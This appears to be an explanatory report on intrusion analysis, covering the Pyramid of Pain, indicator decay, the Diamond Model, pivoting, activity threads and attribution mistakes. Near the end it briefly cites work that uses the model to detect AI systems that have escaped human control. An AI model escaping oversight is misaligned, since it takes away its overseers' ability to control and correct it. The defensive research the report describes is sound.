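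Some spies do avoid reusing malware and infrastructure across victims. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes Mandiant's investigations of a backdoor that suspected Chinese groups had installed at American law firms, technology companies and other organisations. The investigators saw no control domain or malware sample used at more than one victim, and the intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. AI that makes new malware easy to write would make it easier to avoid such reuse.

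### The Pyramid of Pain

*The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013) ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. David Bianco wrote it after Mandiant published a long report on a Chinese group it called APT1. Defenders were loading the report's list of domain names into their security tools, but Bianco thought they were neglecting an appendix on how more than 40 of the group's own tools behaved. That behaviour would have been much harder for the group to change than its domain names.

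The pyramid has six levels, including a hash level he added in January 2014. The table starts with the top level, where change is most painful, and adds examples from the Lockheed Martin case.

| Level | What the attacker must do if defenders block it | March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn new ways of working | Emailing a few people a document that hides a backdoor |
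| Tools | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it | The encryption routine |
| Network and host artefacts | Work out what gave the tool away and alter it | The form of the backdoor's web requests |
| Domain names | Register and host a new one | None reported |
| IP addresses | Switch to another machine or proxy | The address behind the last two emails |
| Hashes | Change a single bit of the file | The installer's hash |

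An attacker whose tools keep getting caught has to spend time on research, development and training to replace them. Bianco argues that if defenders can respond quickly to many of the attacker's techniques, the attacker has to give up or start from scratch.

A week later, in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?*, he combined the pyramid with the kill chain. Analysts pick one threat, sort what they know about it by kill chain step, and rank the indicators within each step by their level on the pyramid. They then mark which indicators they already detect and which they could detect with their existing equipment. At the reconnaissance step, for instance, a company would do better to look for a peculiarity in how the attacker's software requests web pages than to track hundreds of IP addresses that the attacker can replace for free.

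The pyramid ranks indicators by how hard they are for the attacker to change, not by how useful they are to the defender. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) points out that false alarms usually become more common towards the top. A hash identifies one file and almost never matches another, whereas an administrator may have legitimate reasons to use the same technique as an intruder. Finding indicators near the top also takes skilled people. In January 2023 the public database AlienVault held about 5.5 million hashes but only 27,000 malware families and 631 groups. The paper recommends collecting indicators at every level, since an attacker may not bother to change even the easy ones.

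The March 2009 case supports them, because an IP address, from the second-lowest level, may have exposed the zero-day. Bianco also based his ranking on his judgement as a practitioner, not on measurements of how hard each change is for attackers, and Paine and colleagues say that the relationship between pain, fragility and precision still needs research. The order is plausible, though, and defenders have built on it. For example, *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) presents a method for designing detections that are hard to evade.

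### How long an indicator lasts

Indicators go out of date when attackers change their methods, when somebody cleans up a hijacked server, or when a hosting company gives an address to a new customer. An old indicator then causes false alarms. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, a 2019 paper on software for sharing indicators, proposes a score that falls with age:

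score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the indicator's age, τ is the age at which it becomes worthless, and δ sets how quickly the score drops early on. In the paper's examples, τ is about a week for the IP address of a hijacked web server and about two months for a file's hash.

In the Lockheed Martin case, a one-week limit would have been a mistake, because the address from 4 March would have expired on 11 March, twelve days before it appeared again. With δ = 1, which makes the score fall in a straight line, the installer's hash would still have had about two-thirds of its value on 23 March. The one-week figure was for a server whose owner would soon clean it up, which was not the case here, so it makes little sense to give all IP addresses the same lifetime.

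The right lifetime for an indicator also depends on how much harm a missed attack would do compared with the burden of continued monitoring. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) used more than a year of real traffic to study how this tradeoff affects when a system should drop old indicators. A company that designs missiles should presumably keep its indicators longer than most.

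IP addresses have become less useful since 2009. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in nine other countries, warns that most China-linked groups probably now route their attacks through networks of hijacked home routers and other devices. One such network infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. The devices change constantly, and Mandiant found that an address may stay in one of these networks for as little as 31 days, according to Computer Weekly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls this "IOC extinction", because indicators of compromise vanish as fast as defenders discover them.

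A 31-day lifetime would still have covered the 19 days between the two emails sent from the same address in March 2009. Sharing is a bigger problem for campaign analysis. Several groups may use one network, so two attacks from the same address may be unrelated. The NCSC suggests that the largest organisations should track these networks as threats in their own right.

### Knowing how an attacker works

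For Hutchins and colleagues, the main goal of campaign analysis is to learn how intruders operate, though it may also reveal who they are. A filter that recognises the encryption algorithm from March 2009 works no matter who wrote the algorithm, and the 2011 paper never names the attacker. Analysts can also study whom the attacker emails and which files are taken. If the emails keep going to people on one project, the company can give that project extra protection without knowing which government is interested in it.

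Analysts can recognise a campaign by its methods only if each group keeps its habits and different groups have different ones. *To Change Or To Stick*, a 2024 statistical study, offers some evidence that habits differ between groups. It examined which techniques tended to occur together in the records of five groups and found little similarity between the groups. The similarities were mostly in ways of hiding files and looking around a victim's network.

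The evidence that groups keep their habits is weaker. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI*, a 2025 analysis of public threat reports, measured the longest series of techniques that each pair of campaigns shared in the same order. These series were short, and similar to those found in randomly generated campaigns. Even campaigns attributed to the same group often differed substantially. Poor records may explain some of this, because the public data list the techniques observed but not how each attack unfolded. Lockheed Martin's analysts had the emails themselves and could compare details as small as an encryption key.

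Attackers can also copy each other's habits. In *Synthetic APTs*, a 2026 experiment, AI agents imitated five known groups in a simulated company network. Between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. An analyst who relied on techniques alone could have blamed the wrong group, but a defence against those techniques would have been just as useful whoever was attacking.

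## The Diamond Model: describing one step of an attack

Analysts can compare two intrusions only if they recorded the same kinds of facts about each. The kill chain names the steps of an attack but doesn't specify what to record about them. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013) provide a standard record in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*. Their report grew out of asking what method experienced analysts like themselves were already using.

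The Diamond Model describes one step of an attack as an adversary using a capability over infrastructure against a victim. Caltagirone and colleagues call such a step an event. On 4 March 2009, for example, an unknown person (the adversary) sent a PDF with a hidden backdoor (the capability) through a Yahoo account (the infrastructure) to employees of Lockheed Martin (the victim). The model is named after its diagram, a diamond with the adversary at the top, the victim at the bottom, and the capability and infrastructure at the sides.

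### The four features

Analysts rarely know the adversary when they first record an event. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it. One person can be both, but a government that wants missile designs might hire two teams with different tools and servers. If the aerospace company shuts out one team, the government can send the other, and analysts who compare only tools and servers will think they are facing a new adversary.

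A capability is any means of affecting the victim, from guessing passwords by hand to fully automated attacks. Its capacity is the set of flaws it can exploit, and an adversary's arsenal is all of its capabilities. A company that knows the arsenal can compare it with the flaws in its own systems to see which attacks would work. Command and control counts as part of the capability because the malware determines how it communicates, but the server it communicates with is infrastructure.

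Infrastructure is whatever carries the attack to the victim or brings the results back. Besides servers, domain names and email accounts, the 2013 paper's examples include USB sticks left in a car park and a phone's voicemail light flashing Morse code to someone across the street. The adversary controls some infrastructure directly (type 1), while an intermediary, who may not know about the attack, controls the rest (type 2). Both types depend on service providers such as internet companies and domain registrars.

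Victims usually see only the intermediary's machine, such as a router in one of the networks of hijacked devices that China-linked groups use. The attackers may not have built the network themselves. In July 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, described a group that most likely builds such networks for others. An analyst who traces an attack to a machine in such a network may identify the network's builder and miss the attacker.

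The 2013 paper uses "victim persona" for the organisation or person attacked, and "victim asset" for the machine or account attacked. Analysts study the persona to work out why somebody attacked, and the asset to find the flaw the attacker used. Some assets, such as an employee's private webmail account, are outside the organisation's control.

One event's victim can also become the next event's infrastructure. Suppose the attacker takes over the engineer's computer at the aerospace company and uses it to email a supplier. The computer is a victim asset in the first event and infrastructure in the second, where the supplier is the victim. The supplier's analysts see a hostile email from a real customer. If they assume the sending machine belongs to the adversary, they may block the aerospace company when they should call to warn it.

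### An event as a list of facts

Caltagirone and colleagues define an event formally as a tuple, or ordered list. Each entry pairs what the analysts know about a feature with c, their confidence in it:

E = ⟨⟨adversary, c₁⟩, ⟨capability, c₂⟩, ⟨infrastructure, c₃⟩, ⟨victim, c₄⟩, ⟨start time, c₅⟩, ⟨end time, c₆⟩, ⟨phase, c₇⟩, ⟨result, c₈⟩, ⟨direction, c₉⟩, ⟨methodology, c₁₀⟩, ⟨resources, c₁₁⟩⟩

The entries after the victim are the six meta-features, with the timestamp split into a start and an end. An analyst could expand any entry into a longer list. The victim, for instance, might become an organisation, a computer's name, its IP address and the program that the attacker exploited, each with its own confidence value. The email of 4 March might look like this, with invented confidence values:

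| Feature | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Unknown | |
| Capability | PDF with an exploit and an encrypted backdoor | High |
| Infrastructure | Yahoo account; the IP address that connected to it | High |
| Victim | Lockheed Martin employees | High |
| Timestamp | 4 March 2009 | High |
| Phase | Delivery | High |
| Result | Failure | High |
| Direction | Infrastructure to victim | High |
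| Methodology | Targeted email with a malicious attachment | High |
| Resources | Employees' email addresses; a document about a missile defence conference; an exploit | Medium |

Analysts can use timestamps to infer an adversary's working hours and to decide when to trust old information less. They can estimate how often a tool succeeds by comparing results across many events. An event's direction helps a company decide where to put its sensors, since traffic from an infected machine to a server needs different monitoring from an incoming email. The methodology lets analysts compare attacks that share no address or file. Resources are everything the event depends on, including money, knowledge and electricity, though analysts need to list only those they find useful.

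Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately let each user decide how to measure confidence. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how the security company TrendAI scores evidence, with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the evidence itself. An IP address scores D4, meaning "not usually reliable" and "doubtful", because unrelated attackers often use the same one. A custom malware loader scores A2. TrendAI keeps the scores fixed so that its analysts all treat the same evidence alike. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, uses the same scales but lets researchers adjust the default scores. It names an adversary only when it has several pieces of evidence for each of the four features.

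TrendAI's scores measure how well the evidence identifies an attacker, not whether the record is accurate. Lockheed Martin could be almost certain which address had connected to the Yahoo account on 4 March, even though the address revealed little about who was using it. That D4 evidence may have exposed the zero-day on 23 March. A team that stores one confidence value per feature risks confusing the accuracy of a record with how well it identifies the attacker. The 2013 paper lets a team split the value into several parts, which seems worth the extra work.

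### The seven axioms

Caltagirone and colleagues also set out seven axioms. Some define terms, while others are claims about the world that evidence could in principle contradict.

| | Axiom, in paraphrase | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In every event, an adversary takes a step towards a goal by using a capability over infrastructure against a victim, with some result | Definition |
| 2 | Some people and organisations try to break into computers to serve their own ends | Empirical |
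| 3 | Every system has vulnerabilities and exposures | Empirical, but very broad |
| 4 | Every malicious activity has at least two phases that must succeed in order | Mostly definition |
| 5 | Every event needs some outside resource before it can succeed | Mostly definition |
| 6 | An adversary and a victim always have a relationship, however distant or brief | Definition |
| 7 | Some adversaries have the motive and means to keep harming a victim for a long time despite its defences | Empirical; also defines a persistent adversary |

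The fourth axiom is much weaker than the kill chain's similar-sounding claim that an attacker must complete seven steps. Caltagirone and colleagues count choosing a victim as a phase, even if the attacker only picks an IP address at random, so any attack has at least two phases. They doubt that one list of phases fits all malicious activity, and let analysts use the kill chain's list or another. The fifth axiom is also hard to contradict, because electricity counts as a resource. Under the third, even staff who have not learned to avoid malicious links count as an exposure.

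The seventh axiom matters most for defence, and there is good evidence for it. Mandiant's investigators, for example, saw intruders set up new footholds while the victim was trying to remove them. Caltagirone and colleagues say that their model brings measurement, testability and repeatability to intrusion analysis, but the axioms contribute little to this. Analysts can test the specific claims they make from the records, such as that two emails came from the same sender.

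### Why the adversary chose this victim

Five lines connect the features in the diamond. A line between two features means that someone who knows one can normally discover something about the other. One line joins capability to infrastructure, and the other four join each of these to the adversary and the victim. No line joins the adversary to the victim, because a victim normally learns about its attacker through the tools and machines involved.

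The extended Diamond Model adds a social-political feature that describes the relationship between the adversary's needs and what the victim has that could meet them. Caltagirone and colleagues compare the adversary to a consumer and the victim to a producer, because the victim unwittingly supplies a product such as designs, credit card numbers or publicity. Organisations that could meet the same adversary's needs are in a "shared threat space" and have the most to gain from exchanging information. For example, if one aerospace company is attacked, the others may be targets too.

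A second addition, technology, connects capability and infrastructure. If a backdoor looks up a domain name and then sends web requests, the technologies include the domain name system (DNS) and the web protocol HTTP. Analysts have found new malware by looking for odd uses of DNS, without knowing any of the attacker's domains or files.

How hard an adversary tries to keep its access depends on the victim as well as the adversary. The same group may look briefly at one company's files and leave, then spend years inside another. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore place each adversary-victim pair on a spectrum from fleeting to enduring. Victims of opportunity, who happened to be vulnerable at the right time, are at the fleeting end, and the adversary might not notice losing access to them. Victims of interest are at the enduring end, because the adversary would spend money and effort to get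 back into their systems. A pair can also move along the spectrum. If a worm happens to infect a machine at a missile company, the worm's owner may realise what the machine contains and decide to stay.

How persistently an adversary pursues a victim depends on how badly it needs what the victim has, whether anyone else could supply it, how costly and risky the attack is, and how hard the defender resists. Technical defences mostly affect the cost. Caltagirone and colleagues argue that these defences have left adversaries' motives and resources largely untouched, so adversaries soon return. In a case Cheswick documented, technical measures and attempts at public shaming failed to stop the hackers, but a phone call to their mothers worked. A missile company targeted by a foreign intelligence service has fewer options, because it can't give up its missile designs and has no similar way to put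 personal pressure on the attackers.

### From one clue to the next

Pivoting means using one known fact about an attack to find others. Caltagirone and colleagues consider it one of the model's greatest strengths, and they discovered the diamond while working through examples of pivoting. Their main example has five steps, starting with malware on a company's network and ending with a possible adversary. Each step needs different data and can fail in a different way.

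The company first has to find the malware, which takes security software or an attentive employee, and keep a copy. Analysts may then draw the wrong conclusion if they assume that whoever wrote the malware also used it. Many attackers buy malware or download public tools, so two unrelated attackers may use the same program on different networks.

Next, an analyst takes the malware apart and finds the domain name of its control server. This requires skill and a working sample. Malware can contain a backup address that it uses only when the main server doesn't respond, so an analyst who only watches its traffic may miss that address. If the attacker rents the control server, the domain may lead to a business with many criminal customers.

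The analyst then looks up the domain in DNS to find the server's IP address. The domain may have pointed to a different address when the malware contacted it a month ago, so the analyst needs historical DNS records. The attacker may also share the server with innocent businesses.

In the fourth step, the company searches its firewall logs for other machines that contacted the address. Suppose it has 10,000 computers, five of them infected, and 2 percent of the rest have visited an unrelated website on the same server. The search will return about 205 machines, of which only one in 41 is infected. If the company keeps DNS logs, searching them for the attacker's domain would avoid most of these false matches.

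A Vermont electricity company had this problem in December 2016. The US government had published a list of IP addresses connected with a Russian hacking operation, and warned that some of their traffic might be legitimate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, an employee at Burlington Electric set off an alert by checking his Yahoo email. At least 30 percent of the listed addresses belonged to commonly used sites, including servers run by Yahoo and Amazon. The Washington Post wrongly reported that hackers had penetrated the American power grid. Investigators found a criminal toolkit on the employee's laptop, but it appeared to have nothing to do with the Russian operation. Burlington Electric was right to investigate the match, but nobody should have treated it as a finding before the laptop was examined.

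In the fifth step, analysts use registration records to look for the adversary. The record for an IP address often names only a hosting company, so analysts also check who registered the domain. Attackers can give a false name, but Caltagirone and colleagues point out that a false name is still useful if the attacker reuses it. Investigators at Command Five, studying the SKHack attack, searched for other domains with the same registrant. They found many, including some that the adversary had probably prepared but not yet used against the victim. Defenders could block these in advance.

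This last step has become much harder since the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. Lu, Liu and colleagues, in *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, analysed 1.2 billion domain registration records from 2018 and 2019. More than 85 percent of the large providers they studied were hiding the personal details of European registrants on a large scale, and over 60 percent did the same for registrants elsewhere. Of 51 security papers that had used registration data, 69 percent needed information that providers now hide. Police also have trouble getting this information. In May 2026 ICANN (2026), the body that coordinates domain names, said its rules for urgent disclosure requests would not take effect until there was a way to authenticate law enforcement. Those rules would give registrars at most 72 hours to respond.

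The five steps are therefore much more useful for finding infected machines than for identifying an attacker. Even if the company follows them perfectly and ends with a false name, the search can help it clean up its network.

### Starting from another corner

An investigation can begin at any feature, and Caltagirone and colleagues name each approach after its starting point. Most companies take a victim-centred approach because they monitor their own networks. The Honeynet Project takes this approach deliberately by setting up machines for attackers to break into.

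Anti-virus companies more often start with a capability. In its investigation of a campaign called Red October, Kaspersky took apart a piece of malware and searched its customer database for related files. It found more than 1,000, which revealed further control servers. Kaspersky then took over part of this infrastructure so that infected machines contacted its researchers instead of the attackers, a tactic known as sinkholing. The connections revealed victims around the world, including embassies and government offices. Few companies could repeat this investigation because it depended on data from many customers, whereas Command Five's infrastructure-centred search through domain registrations needed far less data.

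An adversary-centred approach would probably reveal the most, but it requires access that hardly anyone has. The FBI used it against a group called the Phonemasters, monitoring their phone calls and modem traffic, which exposed their victims, tools and other members.

Analysts can also start from politics and predict whom an adversary will attack. One team monitored services for Himalayan users because it expected a particular adversary to target them, and it found new malware and servers when the attacks came. Predicting an attack and then observing it is fairly strong evidence. Matching attacks to political events afterwards is weaker evidence, because some event will nearly always match. Cheswick linked intrusions on his network to the Gulf War of 1990–91. Caltagirone and colleagues cite this example, then caution that correlation is not causation.

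### Turning gaps into questions

Most events have empty features at first, and each gap gives analysts something to investigate. For example, they can take the malware apart to look for an unknown server, or search the logs for other victims once they know the server. The resources entry is especially useful because analysts can ask how the adversary obtained each item.

Lockheed Martin's analysts answered one such question when they traced the harmless PDF in the email of 3 March 2009 to AIAA's website. They could then ask whether AIAA's web server had recorded the download. The email of 4 March went to different employees, so the attacker also needed their addresses. Those addresses may have come from a conference list, and analysts could check this by comparing the list with the recipients.

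The conference list is only a hypothesis until somebody checks it, and the record should mark it as one. Caltagirone and colleagues say that most analysis fails to separate hypotheses from facts, and they consider this dangerous. If an analyst writes a guess into the infrastructure entry without labeling it, a colleague may base the next pivot on it.

The Diamond Model works with incomplete records, which makes it useful when nobody can question the attacker. This is one reason *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adopts it for detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. But analysts need at least one event to start from. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) objects that the model organises an investigation without describing what kinds of adversary exist, so it is less suited to studying people who have not yet attacked. The objection is fair,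 although the model's social-political feature at least helps a company think about who might want what it has.

A harder problem arises when the adversary entry should contain more than one name. Cisco Talos warned in 2025 that criminals increasingly divide the work of an intrusion among several groups. One group writes the malware, another distributes it, and a third breaks in and sells the access to a ransomware gang, which locks the victim's files and demands payment. If analysts pivot from the distributor's server, they will find malware from the distributor's other customers and may wrongly attribute it to the first.

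Talos faced this problem in 2023, when intruders spent six days in a company's network. They stole passwords and installed a custom backdoor called LAGTOY. Almost three weeks later, the ransomware group Cactus appeared in the same network. Talos considered three hypotheses: Cactus had done everything, two unrelated groups had broken in, or two connected groups had.

The second wave of activity used none of the first wave's tools or servers, including LAGTOY. The first group had also deleted the user account it created, and a ransomware gang would not normally wait three weeks. This evidence suggested that Cactus had not worked alone. But the second wave began with passwords stolen in the first, so the two groups were connected. Talos then recognised LAGTOY as a backdoor that Mandiant had linked to a group whose break-ins often came before other groups' ransomware attacks. Talos concluded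 with high confidence that this group, which it calls ToyMaker, had given Cactus access.

The passwords are strong evidence of a connection, but they don't show that Cactus paid for them. Talos inferred ToyMaker's business model from the group's history. Talos proposes giving each group its own diamond and labelling the links between them with terms such as "purchased from" or "handover from". This keeps one group's tools out of the other's record while preserving the connection. A defender who knows about the connection and finds LAGTOY on a machine can anticipate that ransomware may soon follow. In this case, there were almost three weeks to act.

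## The Diamond Model: joining steps into attack histories and groups

ToyMaker stole the passwords that Cactus used almost three weeks later. A Diamond event describes a single step of an attack, so it cannot record that one step supplied what a later step needed. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore combine events into activity threads, which link events that led to one another, and activity groups, which collect similar events and threads.

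### Activity threads

An activity thread is a directed graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows:

AT = (V, A)

V is the set of events, and A is the set of arrows, or arcs, between them. An arc runs from event x to event y only if the adversary succeeded at y because of x, and x came directly before y. Analysts sort the events by victim and then by phase, so a drawing of the graph has a column for each victim and a row for each phase. An empty row marks a phase that nobody has observed yet.

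The kill chain is a single line, but a thread can branch, return to an earlier phase or cross into another victim's column. Each arc has four labels:

| Label | What it records |
|---|---|
| Confidence | How sure the analyst is that x led to y |
| And/Or | "And" if y could not have succeeded without this arc, "Or" if the attacker had another route |
| Hypothetical/Actual | Whether evidence supports the arc or the analyst is guessing |
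| Provides | What x supplied that y needed, such as an email address |

The And/Or label comes from Schneier's attack trees. The "Provides" label corresponds to the resources entry of a Diamond event, because whatever event y needs must come from an earlier event or from outside.

### From Gadgets Inc. to a second victim

Caltagirone and colleagues illustrate this with an invented attack on a company called Gadgets Inc.

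| Event | What happened | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker searches the web for Gadgets Inc. | The company's domain name |
| 2 | The attacker searches for its network administrators | Email addresses from their forum posts |
| 3 | The attacker emails them a malicious attachment | A chance that one will open it |
| 4 | One administrator opens it and the exploit runs | Control of the computer |
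| 5 | The computer registers with a control server | A channel for commands |
| 6 | Analysts find a backup server address in the malware | A second possible channel |
| 7 | The malware starts relaying the attacker's connections | Internet access through the administrator's computer |
| 8 | The attacker uses it to search for "most important research ever" | The name of Interesting Research Inc. |
| 9 (hypothesis) | The attacker looks through the administrator's contacts | The name, role and address of that company's chief research officer |
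| 10 | The officer receives the same malware from the administrator's email address | A possible foothold at the second company |

Event 6 is unusual because it records something analysts learned rather than something the attacker did. But it explains why the 2013 paper labels the arcs for the two server addresses "Or". The malware could use either address, so blocking only the main one would not break the thread.

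To send the email in event 10, the attacker needed a network connection, an email account, malware, the officer's address and enough knowledge of the officer to write a convincing message. The search in event 8 supplied the name of the organisation, but no known event supplied the officer's address or role. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore add event 9 as a hypothesis and give low confidence to the arcs that depend on it.

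Analysts then test the hypothesis. It is simple, because earlier events supply everything event 9 needs and they don't have to assume any other events. It also fits the attacker's access, since the attacker already controlled the administrator's computer. The computer's logs may also show whether anyone opened the contact list.

The attacker might instead have found the officer's address on Interesting Research's website. This explanation also requires just one extra event and fits the attacker's access equally well, so only the logs could show which is right. If the attacker did visit the website, Gadgets might have a record of the visit in its web traffic. By writing down both hypotheses, the analysts can see which records to check.

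Vertical correlation fills gaps within one victim's thread. Horizontal correlation connects threads across victims, or uses what analysts learned from one to fill gaps in another. Neither Gadgets nor Interesting Research can draw the whole graph without the other's information. Interesting Research's analysts would see only an email from a real administrator at another company. They would need Gadgets' records to learn that the attacker chose their company through a web search. If they took the malware apart before Gadgets did, they could tell Gadgets about the backup server.

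In the example's third thread, an unknown attacker scans for vulnerable web servers, breaks into one belonging to a third victim and downloads its private documents. Caltagirone and colleagues mark this adversary with a question mark, since it could be the same person as in the other two threads. They draw no arc between this thread and the others because nothing in the first two attacks made this one possible.

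### Habits and paths not yet taken

An adversary process is a part of a thread that analysts expect to see again. The process in the Gadgets example has four parts: a web search for "network administrator", an email with a malicious attachment, a particular exploit, and a web request from the victim's computer. (The 2013 paper attributes the web request to event 6, but it belongs to event 5.) Another thread can match this process even if the attacker has changed every address and file.

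Analysts decide how strict the match must be. A strict process allows no other events between its steps, while an elastic one allows them as long as the steps come in the right order. Elastic matching catches an attacker who adds a step, but it also matches more unrelated attacks.

Many steps in the Gadgets process are too common to identify an attacker. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, counted how many groups use each technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. Of the catalogue's 152 groups, 72 had sent targeted emails with malicious attachments. The search for "network administrator" is more distinctive, but a victim would rarely see it. To help identify a group, a process therefore needs at least one step that is both unusual and visible to the defender.

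Threads record the paths attackers have taken, while an attack graph maps all the paths they could take. Caltagirone and colleagues overlay the threads on the attack graph to make an activity-attack graph. Suppose Gadgets could be attacked through email, an infected website or a USB stick. If four of its last five intruders used email and one used a website, the company might start by weighting these routes 0.8, 0.2 and 0 to estimate how likely attackers are to use each. The graph also shows that an attacker who can no longer use email still has two routes left, so Gadgets can prepare for attacks through infected websites before it blocks email attachments.

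These weights reflect the company's sensors as well as the attackers' preferences. If Gadgets inspects every email but never checks USB sticks, it will record few USB attacks no matter how many there are. The zero means nobody has seen such an attack, which is a poor reason to ignore the route.

### Activity groups

An activity group is a set of events and threads with similar features or processes. Analysts usually form groups to find attacks by the same adversary, but they can also group attacks to find malware by the same programmer or to see which tools several adversaries share. The procedure has six steps:

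1. Define the problem, such as which attacks probably came from one adversary.
2. Choose the features to compare and give each a weight.
3. Create groups from the events and threads already on file.
4. Grow the groups by adding each new event to the most similar one, or to none if confidence is too low.
5. Analyse the groups to answer the original question.
6. Redefine the groups when new evidence reveals mistakes.

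The right features depend on the problem. A shared control server may help to show who ran two attacks, but says little about who wrote the malware. Caltagirone and colleagues write the chosen features as a feature vector for the problem PR:

FV_PR = ⟨⟨f₁, w₁⟩, ⟨f₂, w₂⟩, …, ⟨fₙ, wₙ⟩⟩, where 0 < w ≤ 1

Each f is a feature and each w is its weight. The 2013 paper prints the range as "0 < w ≥ 1", which must be a misprint, because in the paper 1 is the greatest importance and analysts are instructed to leave out any feature with a weight of zero.

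An activity group creation function then takes the problem, the feature vector and the set ET of all events and threads, and returns a set of groups:

AGC(PR, FV_PR, ET) → {AG₁, AG₂, …, AGₙ}

Caltagirone and colleagues do not prescribe a grouping function, since different problems need different ones. Their illustration sorts 17 events and threads into three groups and leaves two events and one thread ungrouped. A thread qualifies if it contains a particular three-step process. Two qualifying threads go into the same group only if events in each share an IP address and a malware hash with at least medium confidence. This rule would rarely join unrelated attacks, but an attacker could defeat it by changing one bit of the malware.

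### How weights and thresholds change the groups

Suppose a company has four threads and compares three features:

| Thread | IP address | Malware | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Address 1 | Backdoor 1 | P |
| B | Address 2 | Backdoor 1 | P |
| C | Address 2 | Backdoor 2 | Q |
| D | Address 3 | Backdoor 1 | Q |

The similarity of two threads is the total weight of the features they share, divided by the total weight of all three features. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the two threads go into the same group, along with anything else already linked to either.

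One analyst trusts addresses and gives them a weight of 1, and gives malware and process 0.5 each. A and B share malware and process, so their similarity is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. B and C share only an address, so their similarity is also 1/2 = 0.5. Another analyst distrusts addresses and gives them a weight of 0.2, with 0.8 for malware and 1 for process. The similarity of A and B is now 1.8/2 = 0.9, and that of B and C is 0.2/2 = 0.1.

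| Threshold | Weights that favour addresses | Weights that favour processes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | {A, B, C}, {D} | {A, B, C, D} |
| 0.5 | {A, B, C}, {D} | {A, B}, {C, D} |
| 0.6 | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | {A, B}, {C}, {D} |

The same four threads can form anything from one group to four. When the first analyst uses a threshold of 0.5, A and C end up in the same group although they have nothing in common, because B resembles both. The calculation cannot show which grouping is right, so the analysts need outside knowledge, such as whether address 2 belongs to a hosting company with hundreds of customers. They can also check which groups help them recognise later attacks, as Cloppert recommends for campaigns.

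Similarity is a different kind of evidence from the causal links in a thread. ToyMaker's break-in led to Cactus's, but the two groups used different tools and servers. Two criminals who buy the same attack kit may carry out nearly identical attacks that have no effect on each other. Defenders can use a causal link to find a step they could have blocked to prevent the next one. For example, if Gadgets had cleaned the administrator's computer after event 5, the attacker could not have used it to reach Interesting Research. Similarity to earlier attacks helps defenders recognise a new one.

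Some related attacks have neither connection. For example, a crime boss may pay for several operations that use different tools and never exchange anything. Caltagirone and colleagues suggest placing such groups in an activity group family based on non-technical links such as shared funding.

### Choosing defences for a whole group

Once analysts have grouped attacks by their likely adversary, they can look for the features that every attack in a group shares. These can serve as the key campaign indicators around which Hutchins and colleagues tell defenders to build countermeasures. In the example, A and B share backdoor 1 and process P, so the company should concentrate on detecting those. If C is added to the group by mistake, the three have no feature in common and the company loses both indicators.

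Defenders can then fill in the kill chain's course-of-action matrix for the attacks they have seen. Caltagirone and colleagues do this for the threads at Gadgets and Interesting Research. Because the attacker found the administrators through their forum posts, a company could plant fake posts or forbid staff to post there. It could filter a malicious email and send back an out-of-office message, so that the attacker thinks the email arrived. The 2011 matrix had nothing under "deny" or "disrupt" for the attacker's final actions, but theirs has firewall rules and network intrusion prevention, probably because the attacker's goal was to relay traffic, which a firewall can block.

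Caltagirone and colleagues advise defenders to prefer measures that take few of their own resources and use up many more of the adversary's. For example, fake forum posts take little effort to write, and an attacker who believes them will waste effort on people who don't exist. Measures that protect several victims at once also prevent the attacker from simply moving to the next company.

"The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis" also suggests that a system could recommend defences automatically when it is, for example, more than 80 percent confident that an event belongs to a known group. This could save time even when an attacker has changed some of the tools. But the confidence estimate is only as reliable as the groups, which can be wrong in several ways.

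### Shared tools and errors that grow

Analysts may put unrelated attacks in one group because the attacks use the same public tool or rented server. Caltagirone and colleagues warn that such mistakes compound, as they do with a bad indicator. For example, if thread C belongs to a different attacker, analysts who search for backdoor 2 will add more of that attacker's intrusions to the group.

A remote-control program called Winnti caused this kind of confusion. Analysts grouped the intrusions that used it and called those responsible the Winnti Group. They later found that several groups had used the program since 2010, according to *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025). Public databases still link these groups under that label.

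Roa and colleagues collected 3,287 names for attackers from 15 sources. They linked two names whenever a source listed one as an alias of the other, and treated each connected set of names as one cluster, which produced 977 clusters. About 62 percent contained a single name, and only 2 percent contained 15 or more, so most of the confusion over names concerns a few famous attackers.

A single doubtful link can greatly change how many names are treated as aliases. In a cluster of 514 names, one link joined 114 names around Lazarus, a North Korean group, to 400 others, many of them associated with China's military. The link came from a company profile that gave "Dark Seoul" as another name for a group called Bronze Edison. If every name in a cluster refers to the same attacker, the cluster contains 131,841 pairs of aliases with the link and 86,241 without it, about 35 percent fewer. Roa and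 colleagues could show the link's effect, but they could not tell from public information whether it was wrong.

Other mergers were plainly mistakes. Two groups had each run an "Operation Daybreak" using a zero-day in Adobe Flash. One source warned in its profiles of both groups that these were different operations, but another list merged them anyway. In another case, a source treated "Grizzly Steppe" as an alias of the Russian group APT29, although the US government had used the name for an operation involving both APT29 and APT28.

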